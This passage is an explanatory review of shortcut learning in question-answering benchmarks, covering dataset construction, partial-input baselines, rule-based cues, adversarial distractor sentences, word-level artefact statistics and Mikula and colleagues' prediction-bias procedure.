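# Shared shortcuts in question-answering benchmarks

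## Question-answering benchmarks and what a shortcut is

Question answering is a task in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. A system receives a question and must return the answer. Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers. Most have one part for training a model and a separate part for testing it. There are many benchmarks, and *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compared 32 of them.

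A model can score well on two question-answering datasets without being able to do the task in general, because both datasets can contain the same superficial cues to the answer. This weakens a common test of robustness, in which researchers train a model on one dataset and check whether it also scores well on another.

### Formats and scores

Most of the evidence on shared cues comes from extractive question answering. The system gets a passage along with the question and answers by marking a span, an unbroken run of words, in that passage. Here is an invented example:

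> The Harrow Bridge opened to traffic in the spring of 1884. Clara Voss designed the bridge after a flood swept away the ferry landing. Edwin Pike, the mayor, paid for the stonework.
>
> Question: Who designed the Harrow Bridge?

The correct span is "Clara Voss". The passage has 33 words, so it has 561 possible spans, from single words up to the whole text. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) gives an average passage length of 137 words and punctuation marks for SQuAD, the best-known dataset of this type. A passage of that length has more than nine thousand possible spans.

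A multiple-choice test gives the system a question and a short list of options, such as Clara Voss, Edwin Pike, the ferry company and the town council, and the system only has to pick one. With four options, guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. On SQuAD, guessing scores only 1.3%, according to the paper that introduced the dataset (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Fisch and colleagues converted several multiple-choice datasets into extractive ones by keeping the correct option where it occurred in the passage and discarding the rest, along with questions that made no sense without their options ("which of the following ..."). Converting extractive questions into multiple-choice ones is harder because someone has to supply plausible wrong options.

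A typical extractive model takes the question and the passage as one sequence of words. For each word in the passage, it computes the probability that the answer starts there and the probability that it ends there, then returns the span with the highest product of the two. Fisch and colleagues built their baseline this way on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Training adjusts the probabilities until the model returns the right spans, but nothing in the procedure specifies what the probabilities should depend on.

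Two scores are standard. Exact match is the share of questions for which the model's answer is identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If P is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference answer, and R is the share of the reference answer's words that the model returned, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

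For the bridge question, the answer "Voss" scores 0 on exact match. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2, so its F1 is 2/3. The answer "Edwin Pike" scores 0 on both exact match and F1. If a question has several reference answers, its F1 is the highest F1 against any of them. A dataset's score is the average over its questions.

People do not score 100% either. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowdworker's answers against those of the others and got 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. Most of the mismatched answers differed only in inessential words, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". A model can therefore fall some way short of 100% exact match without misunderstanding anything.

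A correct answer can also be misleading, because both scores only compare strings of words. If "Clara Voss" also appeared in an unrelated sentence about a garden party, a model that selected the name there would still get full marks under the scoring that Fisch and colleagues used.

### Where the questions and passages come from

Most of the evidence comes from seven extractive datasets. They differ in who wrote the questions and whether the writers could see the passage as they wrote. In the table, "crowdworkers" are people paid to do small tasks online.

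| Dataset | Questions | Who wrote the questions | Did the writers see the passage? | Where the passage came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (2016) | 107,785 | Crowdworkers | Yes | Wikipedia paragraphs |
| NewsQA (2016) | 119,633 | Crowdworkers | No, only a headline and summary points | CNN articles |
| TriviaQA (2017) | 95,956 | Trivia enthusiasts | No | Web pages found through Bing, and Wikipedia articles |
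| SearchQA (2017) | 140,461 | Makers of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* | No | Snippets from Google search results |
| HotpotQA (2018) | 112,779 | Crowdworkers | Yes, a pair of paragraphs | Wikipedia paragraphs |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 307,373 in the training part | Users of Google search | No | A Wikipedia page from the top five search results |
| AdversarialQA (2020) | 36,000 | Crowdworkers competing against a model | Yes | Wikipedia paragraphs |

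For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues showed each worker a paragraph and asked them to write up to five questions and highlight the answers in the text. They told workers to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting from the paragraph. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed workers two paragraphs and asked for questions that required both to answer. A typical question asks about a singer's former band, where one paragraph identifies the singer and the other names the band. In a sample of 100 answers, six were "yes" or "no" rather than spans of text.

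AdversarialQA adds a model to the question-writing process and keeps only questions that the model gets wrong. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had a SQuAD-trained model answer each question as soon as the worker had written it. If the model's answer overlapped with the worker's by more than 40% on F1, it counted as correct and the worker had to try again. The team ran the procedure with three models of increasing strength, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa (a more heavily trained successor of BERT), and collected 12,000 questions with each. Workers beat BiDAF on 59.4% of attempts and RoBERTa on 44.0%.

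NewsQA falls between the datasets whose question writers read the passage and those whose question writers did not. In *NewsQA*, Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) gave the question writers only the headline and summary points of a news article, and rejected questions that repeated too many words from the summary. A separate group of workers then looked for the answers in the full article. Fisch and colleagues class these questions as independent of the passage, but *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) does not, because the summaries derive from the articles.

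TriviaQA and SearchQA pair existing questions and answers with text found afterwards. For TriviaQA, Joshi and colleagues took questions from 14 quiz websites, searched for documents, and kept those that contained the answer string. Such a document may mention the answer without supporting it. In a sample they checked, the text contained the facts needed to answer the question in 79.7% of cases for Wikipedia and 75.4% for the web. In *SearchQA*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017) ran *Jeopardy!* clues through Google and attached about 50 snippets to each, after deleting snippets that repeated the clue word for word.

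The questions in *Natural Questions* also come from elsewhere, but a person chose the supporting text. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues had annotators read a Wikipedia page and mark a long answer, usually a paragraph, and a short answer inside it where the page had one. Fisch and colleagues' version uses the long answer as the passage, so the model has much less text to search than the annotator did.

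### Spurious features and shortcuts

During training, a model picks up features that fit the training data. A feature is a property of the question and passage that leads to an answer. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, call a feature spurious if some valid example of the task contradicts it. A feature can point to the right answer in every example of a dataset and still be spurious if a valid example outside the dataset contradicts it. Researchers also call spurious features biases. A shortcut is a rule for answering that uses a spurious feature.

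Take this rule: answer a "who" question with the person's name that stands nearest to a word from the question, leaving aside small words like "the". In the bridge passage "Clara Voss" stands right beside "designed", while nine words separate "Edwin Pike" from the nearest "bridge". The rule returns "Clara Voss" and earns full marks, exactly as a model would that had worked out who did what. Now change the second sentence:

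> Clara Voss, a cousin of Edwin Pike, designed the bridge after a flood had swept away the ferry landing.

The question and the correct answer are the same, and a human reader would have no trouble. But "Edwin Pike" is now next to "designed", while five words separate "designed" from "Clara Voss", so the rule returns the mayor's name. By Mikula and colleagues' definition, this single passage is enough to make nearness a spurious feature. Anti-shortcut examples are valid examples on which a given shortcut leads to a wrong answer or no answer.

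The words "a given shortcut" matter because a model can be free of one shortcut and dependent on another. A test therefore has to specify which shortcut it is about. For example, another rule, "take the first person's name in the passage", returns "Clara Voss" for both the original and the altered passage. Defeating that rule would require moving the sentence about the mayor to the front, but if the second sentence kept its original wording, the nearest-name rule would still work.

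The definition may be too strict to be useful alone. A single valid counterexample, however odd, makes a rule spurious, so almost any simple rule qualifies, even one that works 99 times in 100. How much a spurious feature matters depends on how heavily the model relies on it and how often counterexamples occur. The definition also requires agreement on what counts as a valid example, and dataset builders do not always agree. SQuAD's format requires the passage to contain an answer to every question. In NewsQA, 9.5% of the questions have no answer in the article, and Trischler and colleagues included them deliberately. The assumption that the passage always contains the answer is therefore a spurious feature in NewsQA's version of the task but not in SQuAD's.

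### Testing on a second dataset

In-distribution (ID) testing uses new questions from the same dataset as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) testing uses another dataset for the same task. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) describes SQuAD as still the default training set for most of the popular question-answering models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In the paper's tests, the large version of RoBERTa, trained on SQuAD, reached 87.9% exact match on SQuAD's own validation questions, but only 58.4% on Natural Questions, 46.9% on NewsQA, 45.2% on TriviaQA, 33.8% on AdversarialQA and 19.1% on SearchQA. Given such large drops, people might naturally assume that a model whose score drops less has learned more of the task.

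The supposition is partly right, because a feature that is right for the task in general has to hold on any valid example, including those in a second dataset. But holding on both datasets is, as Mikula and colleagues put it, "merely a necessary and not a sufficient condition" for a feature to be robust, because the second dataset may also have few anti-shortcut examples. Suppose someone collects a new set of passages about bridges from another county's newspapers, where reporters also liked to put the designer's name next to the verb. The nearest-name rule will do well on the new set, and a model's good score will reflect the reporters' habits as much as anything it has learned. A model that relies heavily on the rule could even outscore one that relies on it less, yet be more likely to fail on a sentence like the one about the cousin. Both Mikula and colleagues and Štefánik and colleagues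 found that real datasets do share shortcuts.

Low scores also need careful interpretation. By Fisch and colleagues' count, TriviaQA's passages are nearly six times as long as SQuAD's, and roughly a fifth to a quarter of its questions come with text that does not fully support the answer. The drop from 87.9% to 45.2% may come partly from shortcuts that stopped working and partly from these differences, but we cannot tell how much comes from each using the two scores alone.

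Most of the evidence concerns BERT and similar models. Researchers first train these models on large amounts of plain text, then fine-tune them (train them further) on a single question-answering dataset. Later large language models usually answer from instructions in a prompt, without fine-tuning on a single dataset, so finding out whether they use the same shortcuts requires separate tests.

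## Finding the shortcuts a dataset allows

Researchers look for possible shortcuts by deleting part of the input, writing simple answering rules, altering passages, and counting how often words appear with correct answers. These procedures find different cues, so a dataset can seem free of shortcuts under one procedure even when another finds them.

### Removing the question or the passage

Some shortcuts use only part of the input. If the answer to most questions about a news article were the person it mentions most often, a model could score well without the questions. A partial-input baseline is a model that gets only part of the input, such as the passage without the question. Researchers compare its score with that of a model that gets the full input.

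In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) built question-only and passage-only baselines for five datasets. They scrambled the unwanted part instead of deleting it, so that existing models would run without changes. For the passage-only version, they gave each passage a randomly chosen question but kept the original answer. For the question-only version of SQuAD, they replaced each passage with random words and scattered the answers to that passage's questions among them.

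| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN (% correct) | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What (% correct) | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test, missing names (% correct) | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs (% correct) | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |

All the datasets below SQuAD in the table are fill-in-the-blank tests, in which the "question" is a sentence with a word or name missing. For missing verbs, where the team used a weaker model than for names, the model did slightly better with the sentence alone than with the story included. In Who-did-What, a model that never saw the right question still picked the right person more than half the time, but a random guess succeeds more than a quarter of the time because each question has only 3.5 candidates on average.

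Kaushik and Lipton concluded from the low scores that SQuAD is "unusually carefully-designed". But their test only detects cues that lie wholly in the question or wholly in the passage. The nearest-name rule from the bridge example needs both, so it fails when either is scrambled. A dataset could therefore have a very low partial-input score even if that rule answered every question correctly.

A high score can also be misleading. In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) deleted every question word from a later version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, and BERT still scored 50.1 F1. BERT had answered "no answer" every time, which is correct for about half of the questions in that dataset.

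Most of the paper concerns smaller deletions. Sugawara and colleagues trained BERT on ten datasets, then removed twelve kinds of information, one at a time. On the original SQuAD, the model scored 91.5 F1 with nothing removed. It scored 90.3 with the passage's sentences in random order, 80.7 without function words such as "the" and "of", and 62.1 with the words of each sentence shuffled. The model scored 68.5 when given only the sentences that shared the most words with the question.

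In one of these tests, the model was trained on text with every word replaced by a code for its part of speech and a number. The codes preserved which words in the question appeared again in the passage, but removed their meanings. The model still scored 61.2. For a question asking to whom the Virgin Mary reputedly appeared at Lourdes in 1858, it correctly selected the three codes that stood for "Saint Bernadette Soubirous".

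If even one model answers a question correctly both before and after some information is deleted, the question does not require that information. A failure after the deletion does not show that the information is required, because another model might have succeeded. For example, on SQuAD passages with all their words shuffled, BERT scored 35.9 after normal training but 68.0 after training on shuffled passages. The lower score therefore greatly understates how much of SQuAD a model can answer without word order.

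### Writing the shortcut down as a rule

Deleting information can show that a dataset contains some cue, but not what the cue is. Another approach is to write the suspected shortcut as an explicit rule and check which questions it answers.

Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, proposed the rule that an answer should be of the type the question calls for and have many of the question's words around it. Their example is a SQuAD question about when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage says that building took place in many palaces and churches, and a later sentence lists Krasinski Palace (1677–1683), Wilanow Palace (1677–1696) and St. Kazimierz Church (1688–1692). A careful reader has to connect the two sentences, but applying the rule only requires picking the date next to the church's name, since "when"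 calls for a date.

They turned the rule into a small model that scores every span of up to ten words. If s and e are the positions where a span starts and ends, its score is

g(s, e) = g_type(s, e) + g_ctxt(s, e)

The type score measures how well the span fits the answer type implied by the question's "who", "when" or "what year". The context score depends on how many of the question's words, or similar words, occur within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side of the span. The team also built a more flexible model, FastQA, which reads the passage in order with the question's words flagged. FastQA was competitive with much more complicated systems of the time. The team inspected its answers, which suggested that it mostly followed the rule. This is indirect evidence about the rule, because FastQA could also learn other things.

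Rules can also sort a dataset's questions into those that a shortcut answers and those that it does not. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, did this for extractive question answering with three rules:

- **Position:** the answer is in the first sentence of the passage.
- **Word matching:** the answer is in the sentence that shares the longest unbroken run of words with the question.
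- **Type matching:** the answer is the only name, date or other named entity of its type in the passage.

The bridge question from earlier, "Who designed the Harrow Bridge?", is an anti-shortcut example for all three. The answer, Clara Voss, is in the second sentence, while the longest run of words shared with the question, "the Harrow Bridge", is in the first. The passage also names two people, so the answer type does not single her out. Yet the nearest-name rule answers the question correctly. A small change in a rule's wording can therefore move a question from one group to the other.

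Shinoda and colleagues prefer rules to partial-input baselines because a rule sorts the questions the same way every time, while a baseline's results depend on the choice of model and random variation in training. But a rule only covers a cue that somebody has already thought of.

Mikula and colleagues assembled the longest list of such cues for extractive question answering. They took five from earlier work and added the last two in the table. For each cue, they compute an attribute of every question, usually a number. The right-hand column shows their definitions applied to the bridge question.

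| Feature | Computed attribute | Bridge question |
|---|---|---|
| Question-word distance | Number of words between the answer and the nearest word from the question | 0 ("designed" is next to "Clara Voss") |
| Shared words | Number of different words that occur in both question and passage | 4 ("designed", "the", "Harrow", "Bridge") |
| Answer position | Rank of the sentence that contains the answer | 2 |
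| Keyword similarity | Similarity of question and answer, from 0 to 1, with more weight on rarer words | 0 (no words in common) |
| Answer length | Length of the answer | 2 words |
| Matching named entities | Number of named entities in the passage of the type that the question calls for | 2 (Clara Voss, Edwin Pike) |
| Position of the question's subject | Whether the answer comes before the question's grammatical subject, after it, or after several mentions of it | None (the subject is "who", which is not in the passage) |

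Computing most of these attributes requires the correct answer, so a model could not follow them as rules. Researchers use them to sort questions, and Mikula and colleagues then compare a model's scores on questions with high and low values. The attributes can also reflect ordinary difficulty. Long answers are harder for both people and models to reproduce word for word, so a lower exact-match score on them need not come from a shortcut.

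### Adding a misleading sentence

Researchers can also alter a passage in a way that should not affect the answer, and see whether the model's answer changes. The best-known experiment of this type is by Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They added a sentence to the end of SQuAD passages that resembled the question but did not answer it. Their main method, AddSent, has four steps:

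1. Change the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Take a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list covering 26 types. In this example, the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
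4. Have five crowdworkers fix the grammar, each separately, and three more reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the real answer.

This leaves up to five sentences for each question. AddSent tries them all on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A milder version, AddOneSent, picks one at random.

Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models on 1,000 SQuAD questions. Under AddSent, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and the best model scored only 46.6. Under AddOneSent, the average was about 46.6.

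People did much better than the models. Their F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under AddSent, but Jia and Liang attribute much of that fall to AddSent keeping the worst result from several attempts, since people make occasional mistakes on any passage. Under AddOneSent, their F1 fell only to 89.2. So the added sentences did not make the questions much harder for a reader who understood them, and the models' errors must come largely from how they choose answers.

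The experiment shows less clearly which cue misled the models. An added sentence repeats words from the question, offers an answer of a suitable type, and always comes last in the passage. Jia and Liang tried to separate some of these cues for four of the models by searching for ten-word strings, grammatical or not, that would lower the models' scores the most. Average F1 fell from 75.7 to 46.1 when the search could use only common English words, and to 6.7 when it could also use words from the question.

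All sixteen models predate BERT, so their scores are out of date. Because the misleading sentences are not in SQuAD, the design can expose a weakness in a model but can't establish how often that weakness leads to correct answers on the dataset.

### Counting words in the answer options

Multiple-choice tests allow a more direct search for cues, because every option is either right or wrong. In a test with four options, if a word is unrelated to correctness, about a quarter of the options containing it should be correct. If the share is much higher, a model can gain marks by favouring options with that word. Such words are often annotation artefacts, spurious features created by how people wrote or labelled the dataset's examples.

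Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard statistical test to find them. Let n be the number of options that contain the word, p̂ the share of those options that are correct, and p₀ the share expected by chance. Then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

The top of the fraction is the word's departure from chance, and the bottom is the typical size of that departure for a word with no real connection to correctness. Suppose a word occurs in 400 options and 35% of them are correct, against 25% by chance. The bottom is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 400), or about 0.0217, so z is 0.10 / 0.0217, or about 4.6.

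For a single word chosen in advance, a z that high would occur by chance only about twice in a million tries. But researchers usually test a whole vocabulary at once, and with enough words, some will score highly by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words and raised their threshold to account for this, to a z of about 5, which the word in the example would just miss.

A word can also have a high z without being a useful cue. A word that occurs in 40,000 options and is correct 26% of the time gets the same z of 4.6, although a model would gain almost nothing from using it. The statistic measures how sure we can be that the rate at which a word is correct differs from chance, and larger datasets let it detect smaller differences.

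Shinoda and colleagues applied the test to two four-option datasets. In RACE, which comes from school examinations, the highest values were 23.6 for "and" and 20.7 for both "above" and "may". "Above" probably has a high value because of options like "all of the above". In ReClor, a test of logical reasoning, the highest value was 6.7, for "a".

The formula printed in their paper lacks "− p₀", which is almost certainly a misprint. Without the subtraction, a word that is correct exactly 25% of the time in 400 options would get a z of 11.5 instead of 0. The published values don't fit the printed formula either. The z for "the" in ReClor is 4.9, which under that formula would mean that "the" occurs in at most about 70 options, assuming that at least a quarter of them are correct. The formula in Gardner and colleagues' paper includes the subtraction.

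Gardner and colleagues also model how these cues arise. Imagine a person collecting examples for a task with two labels, positive and negative, where some word is equally common under both. Whenever the word turns up with a negative label, the person rejects the example with probability r and draws another. For every positive example with the word, 1 − r negative ones survive, so the share of positive examples among those with the word is

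1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

The share of positive examples among those kept is 1/2 if the person rejects none, and rises to 2/3 if they reject half of the negative examples. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change this share and only makes the cue easier to detect. Adding annotators helps if their habits differ, but not if they all share the habit or have read the same instructions.

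Word counts measure how often each word appears with each label, so they do not transfer directly to extractive questions, where the answer could be any of thousands of spans. They also miss any cue that depends on a combination of words.

### Whether every single-word cue is spurious

Gardner and colleagues conclude from their test that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, because no single word should predict the label in any task that requires understanding language. Their main example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word usually goes with a positive review, but a competent reader knows about negation and sarcasm and would not judge a review by that word alone. The researchers argue that a model that does so has learned reviewers' habits rather than how words combine to form meaning.

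They make a small exception for one correlation, which they accept as a fact about the language and not an artefact. In a task about which word a phrase belongs to, the phrase in a sentence with "have" and "of" almost always attaches to the noun, because "have of" is archaic or very unusual English.

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) accept that any word can mislead a model, but doubt that removing the correlations is a good response. One problem is that balancing single words can leave pairs of words that still predict the label. Suppose a training set has four examples, where "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the z-statistic detects no correlation. A model can still memorise the four pairs, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains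 "very good".

Balancing pairs of features too, then triples and so on, removes more shortcuts but eventually leaves nothing to learn. Suppose the task is to say whether exactly one of two binary digits is a 1. Neither digit alone predicts the answer, but together they determine it. Balancing the pairs by adding each one again with the opposite answer makes the task impossible to learn.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also think some of these correlations are worth keeping. If someone asked in 2022 who the president of the United States was, a sensible system would say Joe Biden, even though the right answer would be different if the conversation were about 2019 or a television drama. People leave a lot unsaid and rely on each other to fill in the most likely context. This argument seems right for systems that have to answer with little context, but it is weaker for extractive question answering,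 where the passage supplies the context and the benchmark is supposed to test whether the model uses it.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that Gardner and colleagues treat very different correlations as the same. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the review positive, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes it negative. Only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense, meaning that the word predicts the label without affecting it.

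Eisenstein also works out when no word in a dataset would predict the label. In his simplified model of restaurant reviews, half of all positive reviews would have to use a negated phrase such as "wasn't disappointing", and half of all negative ones a phrase such as "wasn't delicious". Hardly any real text is like that, so almost every word will correlate with some label. Even in that balanced dataset, adding "not" to a review would reverse its meaning. He concludes that a word must correlate with the label to be spurious in the causal sense, but that correlation alone isn't enough, and that deciding which correlations matter takes knowledge of the task.

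In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) express this distinction as two probabilities. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that the label changes when someone replaces the feature with something else that fits the context. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label produces the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a good model should ignore it. "Not" has high necessity but low sufficiency, so a good model has to take it into account and goes wrong only if it ignores the surrounding words.

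This distinction applies to the cues in extractive question answering. Moving the sentence about Clara Voss to the start of the bridge passage does not change who designed the bridge, so answer position should not affect a good model's answer. But if "designed" became "photographed", Clara Voss would no longer be the answer, so even a model that understands the passage should be somewhat sensitive to words from the question.

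Cues that a good model has to use are harder to test for, because the tester must keep the cue and change something else, which can introduce new difficulties. Joshi, Pan and He show how much this can matter in the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A known shortcut is to say yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words. RoBERTa was right on 93.6% of the pairs from its own benchmark where this shortcut fails, but on only 56.2% of the pairs that other researchers had constructed to defeat it. The constructed pairs relied on grammar that was rare in the benchmark, such as the passive voice, so the lower score may partly reflect unfamiliar sentences. The same caution applies to Jia and Liang's added sentences.

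### Cues in the data and cues in the model

Searching a dataset for shortcuts cannot establish that a particular model uses them. Gardner and colleagues tested whether models use the word statistics they had found by giving trained models a single word as the entire input. On SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs, the model was 8 to 15 percentage points more confident in a label when given the words with the highest z for that label than when given those with the lowest. On RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was only 2 points. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and that models may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

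When several cues are available, models learn some more than others. Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa only on questions where all three of their extractive rules worked, then tested them on questions where only one did. On both SQuAD and Natural Questions, both models did best where only the position rule worked. They also did better where one of the other rules worked than where none did, so they had learned a mixture of the rules. RoBERTa did better than BERT on questions where none of the rules worked, although they share the same architecture and were trained on the same questions.

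In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of answer position alone. They trained models on only the 28,263 SQuAD training questions whose answers are in the first sentence of the passage, about a third of the total. BERT then scored 85.8 F1 on new questions with answers in the first sentence, but 12.1 on questions with answers elsewhere. Its overall score was 37.5, compared with 85.1 when they trained it on the same number of randomly chosen questions, so the smaller training set did not cause the drop. Shuffling the sentences in the biased training passages raised the overall score to 81.9.

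The experiment shows that BERT can learn to depend on position when the training data doesn't penalize it for doing so. Ordinary SQuAD is much less extreme, though its answers are still in the first sentence more often than in any other. When Ko and colleagues trained BERT on the full dataset, it scored 88.7 on questions with answers in the first sentence and 88.6 on the rest. This comparison shows no sign that the model relied on position.

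## Measuring how far a model relies on a shortcut

The simplest way to measure reliance is to sort the test questions into two groups by a cue and compare the model's scores on them, as Ko and colleagues did for answer position. Mikula and colleagues turned this comparison into a procedure for any cue that a program can compute. They call the result prediction bias.

### The procedure

One example is question-word distance, the number of words between the answer and the nearest word from the question. The test uses the 10,570 questions in SQuAD's validation set.

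1. Compute the distance for every question.
2. Choose a threshold, which for this feature is 7 words.
3. Split the questions at the threshold. There are 8,919 at or below it and 1,651 above it.
4. Draw 800 questions at random from the first group and compute the model's exact match on them. Do this 100 times, then do the same for the second group.
5. For each group, discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the 100 scores. What remains is a 95% interval.
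6. Subtract the top of the lower interval from the bottom of the higher one. If the intervals overlap, the prediction bias is zero.

If L and U are the lower and upper ends of each group's interval, then

prediction bias = max(0, L₁ − U₂, L₂ − U₁)

Bootstrapping means drawing repeated samples from the same data to estimate how much a score would change if the test had contained different questions.

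Suppose a model answers 88% of the first group correctly and 78% of the second. For a score p on 800 questions, the interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/800) to either side. That is 2.25 percentage points for the first group and 2.87 for the second, which gives intervals of about 85.75–90.25 and 75.13–80.87. The reported gap is the distance between the nearer ends, 85.75 and 80.87, so a raw gap of 10 points is reported as about 4.9.

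At these scores, any raw gap under about 5 points comes out as zero, so a model with a prediction bias of zero may still rely on the feature a little. The deduction also depends on the model's accuracy. It is about 4 points when both groups score near 90% and about 7 when both score near 50%, so the weaker model needs a larger raw gap to get the same prediction bias.

Larger samples would narrow the intervals and so reduce the deduction. If each sample in the example were as large as its group, the result would be about 7.3 points instead of 4.9 for the same model and questions. Using samples of 800 every time gives features with large and small groups about the same deduction, but it makes the absolute values hard to interpret. Mikula and colleagues warn against using two similar values to claim that a model relies more on one feature than on another.

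They put the chance that the true gap is at least as large as the reported one at 0.975 × 0.975, or about 95%. This estimate is cautious because it counts only cases where both true scores fall on the safe side of their limits, and the true gap can exceed the reported one even when only one does. In the worked example, the chance is closer to 99.7%. Both figures assume that the researcher fixed the threshold before seeing the results.

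Small differences between models are less certain than these percentages suggest. With only 100 samples, the two or three most extreme scores determine each end of an interval, so repeating the procedure on the same model could easily change the result in the example by half a point. Mikula and colleagues also trained each model only once. Bootstrapping estimates how much the result would change with different questions, but not how much it would change if they retrained the model from a different random start.

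### Choosing the threshold

The team searched for the threshold that gave the largest prediction bias. They tried values in steps of 1, or 0.1 for features that run from 0 to 1. They required at least 1,600 questions in each group, twice the sample size, unless a feature had only one useful threshold. This exception applied to keyword similarity, where the group with the lower score has only 954 questions.

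Choosing the largest of several noisy gaps biases the result upward. With groups of 8,919 and 1,651 questions, chance typically moves the gap by about one point, and neighbouring thresholds put most questions in the same groups, so this bias is probably smaller than the 5-point deduction from subtracting intervals. Choosing the threshold on half of the questions and measuring the gap on the other half would remove the bias.

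The minimum group size can instead make the measured gap too small. For question-word distance, the smaller group has only 51 questions more than the minimum, so a higher threshold might have given a larger gap but left a group too small to qualify. This is one reason Mikula and colleagues describe prediction bias as a lower bound.

A more serious problem is that the threshold with the largest gap may not separate the questions a shortcut answers correctly from those it doesn't. Štefánik and colleagues, who used the same procedure in 2025, describe the two groups this way, but the description is only approximate. In the altered bridge passage, where the designer is "Clara Voss, a cousin of Edwin Pike", the nearest-name rule picks the wrong person. But at most five words separate the right answer from a word in the question, so the example would go into the short-distance group, along with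 examples where the rule works.

The threshold for matching named entities has a similar problem. The team suspected that a passage with several names of the right type would confuse a model that only looks for a name. But the search produced a threshold of 0, which separates passages with no matching name from passages with at least one. A passage with one matching name, where looking for a name works perfectly, is therefore in the same group as a passage with ten.

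The formula also gives the same result whichever group has the higher score. For keyword similarity, the lower-scoring group in SQuAD has 954 questions. These are almost certainly the ones whose answers repeat distinctive words from the question, since few SQuAD answers do. If so, the models do worse when question and answer share keywords, although the paper describes the shortcut as relying on such a match. The models may instead have learned that answers usually avoid the question's words. To interpret a prediction bias, a reader needs to know the threshold and which group scored lower.

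### When a smaller gap is not an improvement

A model's prediction bias can fall because the model gets worse. The model that scored 88% on the first group and 78% on the second has a prediction bias of 4.9. A second model that scored 80% and 78% would have a prediction bias of zero, because its intervals overlap, even though it is less accurate on the first group and no more accurate on the second.

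Mikula and colleagues report the score on the worse group next to every prediction bias. When the gap between the groups shrinks and this score rises, the model has improved on the harder group. If the score instead stays the same or falls as the gap shrinks, the model has only lost accuracy on the easier group.

Some groups of questions, such as those with long answers, are also harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. To estimate this natural difficulty, the team used SQuAD's validation set, which has answers from three annotators. They scored one annotator's answers against another's, as if the first annotator were a model, and computed a prediction bias on the same groups of questions. They took the lowest value among the annotators as the human reference.

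The human reference is 13.6 points for answer length but 0.7 or less for each of the other six features, so natural difficulty explains little of the models' gaps on those six. For example, people do almost equally well whether the answer is near the question's words or far from them, with a prediction bias of 0.3 points.

The human reference measures how well people agree on the exact words of an answer, not how well they understand the passage. On the longer answers, the annotators matched each other 69.8% of the time, while RoBERTa-large matched the reference answers 78.1% of the time. The model had learned from SQuAD's training data how the dataset's annotators tend to mark answers. A model can therefore have a smaller gap than people do.

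Using the lowest value among the annotators also maximizes the models' apparent excess over people. The comparison only accounts for difficulties that people share with models. If passages with distant answers contain more unusual sentence structures, which people handle easily but models don't, the models will have a larger gap even if they never use distance as a cue.

### Comparing pre-trained models

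Mikula and colleagues used the procedure to compare seven models, all from 2022 or earlier. They fine-tuned five of them on SQuAD:

- BERT-base, the smaller of the two standard sizes of BERT.
- RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large, which use BERT's design but had far more pre-training data.
- ELECTRA-base, whose pre-training consisted of spotting words that another model had replaced.
- T5-large, which writes out its answer instead of marking a span.

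The other two, T0 and Flan-T5-large, had already learned many tasks from written instructions, and the team tested them without further training. T0's training excluded SQuAD, while Flan-T5's covered more than 1,800 tasks, including SQuAD.

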